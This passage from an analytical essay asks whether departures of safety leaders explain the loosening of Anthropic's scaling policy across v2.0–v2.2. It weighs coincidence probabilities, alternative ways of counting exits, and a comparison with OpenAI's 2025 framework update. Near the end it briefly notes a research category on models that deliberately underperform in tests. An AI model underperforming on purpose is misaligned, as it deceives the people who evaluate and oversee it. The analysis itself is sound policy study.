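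Checking several revisions makes it more likely that an exit will come shortly before one of them by coincidence. If exits happen at random and average two a year, there is about a 71% chance that at least one of v2.0, v2.1 and v2.2 would have had an exit in the 90 days before it. Extending the window from 90 to 180 days also raises the chance for a single revision, from 39% to 63%.

The same arithmetic limits what one can infer from Anthropic's lack of exits. At two exits a year, there would be about a 29% chance of seeing none in the 90 days before any of the three revisions. Their absence before these revisions is therefore not very surprising, even at a company with moderate turnover.

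Real exits often cluster, because one resignation can prompt another. For the same yearly total, clustering leaves more 90-day periods with no exits, so the chance of a match is lower than these figures. But when a cluster comes just before a revision, a critic can list several names, which makes the coincidence look like stronger evidence than it is.

The evidence for the departure explanation would be stronger if the leader who left had been responsible for the duty that the company then loosened, and if drafts showed that the wording changed after the departure. Both would rarely be true if departures were unrelated to the revisions.

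### What if one counts exits differently?

Sekhon warns that measurement error can lead researchers to rule out a real cause. A missed or misclassified event could look like an exception to a rule that has none. The definition used here excludes the two Anthropic events most open to dispute: the change of Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 and Schulman's departure in February 2025.

The table shows the result if one or both count. The last column applies the illustrative chances of 40%, 70% and 50% to the claim that exits make loosening more likely. A number above 1 supports that claim, and a number below 1 is evidence against it.

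| Extra events counted | Days allowed before a revision | Loosenings still without an exit | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | v2.0, v2.1, v2.2 | × 0.51 |
| Officer's handover | 90 | v2.1, v2.2 | × 0.90 |
| Schulman's departure | 90 | v2.0, v2.2 | × 0.90 |
| Schulman's departure | 120 | v2.0 | × 1.57 |
| Both | 90 | v2.2 | × 1.57 |
| Both | 120 | None | × 2.74 |

If a handover counts as a leadership change, v2.0 does involve one. It is still a poor example of the departure explanation because McCandlish stayed and could keep objecting.

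Schulman's departure counts for v2.1 under either time limit, but it came 98 days before v2.2, so it counts for that version only under the 120-day limit. Nothing about how policies are drafted favors 90 days over 120, so a result that depends on those eight days should be given little weight.

The claim that a revision requires a safety leader's departure fails for every revision in the table except the last. To make the others fit, one has to count a handover between two people who stayed, treat Schulman as a safety leader although he is not known to have led a team at Anthropic, and allow more than 90 days between a departure and a revision. Even then, v2.2 fits badly, because the head of security had not left.

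The claim that exits raise the chance of loosening is much more sensitive to these choices. Depending on them, the same three revisions can halve its odds or nearly triple them. Anthropic's record up to the end of 2025 therefore can't settle the claim, whether one starts out believing or doubting it.

Someone who relied on the website's version history, where Anthropic describes v2.1 as "minor updates", would probably classify that version as a tightening, and so might someone who judged each version by its overall effect, since v2.1 also added a weapons threshold. Under either approach, v2.0 and v2.2 are still loosenings, and one clear case is enough to refute necessity.

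One could also look at Anthropic's conduct rather than its promises. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. It came two to three months after Coxon and Benton made their warnings public.

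This would be an example of departures followed by greater caution if both men counted as safety leaders and the outcome measured were the company's caution in practice. But neither man is known to have led a team, and a delay does not tighten the policy. Still, a study that looks only at revisions may miss some effects of departures.

### How far does one company's record reach?

Anthropic is only one case, and its founders had already left OpenAI, several of them over safety. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, both co-founders, decide which amendments to propose. Losing a team head may matter less there than at a company where hired managers are the main advocates of safety. Anthropic's safety researchers may also stay through changes that would have made them leave another company, because they see few better places to go.

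Anthropic is also unusual in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board must consult on amendments. If trustees raise some of the objections that safety leaders would raise elsewhere, a leader's departure would do less damage at Anthropic than at a company without a trust. This limits how far one can generalise about the effect of departures. But a single counterexample can still refute the claim that departures are necessary, even if it comes from an unusual company.

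Leaders who stay may simply agree with management. If so, Anthropic kept its safety leaders but had little internal opposition to lose. Kaplan, Clinton and Karnofsky all publicly defended looser terms, which fits this interpretation, although none of them had to reveal what he argued for in private. A commenter on Greenblatt's criticism of v2.2 suggested instead that Anthropic's staff have integrity, but not enough to withstand the pressures on them.

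This objection is persuasive, but it replaces the departure explanation with a different one. If policies loosen when nobody in authority disagrees, a departure is only one way that can happen. A company can also persuade its critics, or promote or hire people who share its view. Counting departures would then be a poor way to predict policy changes.

The safety researchers who arrived from OpenAI may have had no power over the policy either. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a say over amendments and releases, and is also responsible for checking major contracts against the policy and overseeing the resources for carrying it out. Leike and Schulman never held that post. Another commenter in the discussion of v2.2 doubted that ordinary employees could influence high-stakes decisions by pressuring the leadership, though new evidence might change the leaders' views. The arrivals from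 OpenAI are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had unusually strong internal resistance.

Karnofsky is the clearest example of a new hire who did influence the policy, and he used that influence to argue for removing its central promise. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. So a company can change direction because of who joins, even if nobody leaves.

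OpenAI, which lost safety leaders and later revised its own policy, offers an imperfect comparison. Its best-known departures in 2024 were those of Leike and Schulman, both covered in The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. In April 2025, about eight months after Schulman left and eleven after Leike resigned, OpenAI issued a new version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of dangerous ability, which no longer include persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) write in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that other rules would cover persuasion, and that the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system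 without comparable safeguards. The update also introduced safeguards reports and new research categories, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. Anthropic had made a similar exception for competitors and added its own safeguards reports six months earlier, without a known departure, which suggests that the two companies were responding to some of the same pressures. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's update came shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews, another possible sign of pressure. Departures may still have made OpenAI's changes easier, but the two companies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate their effect.
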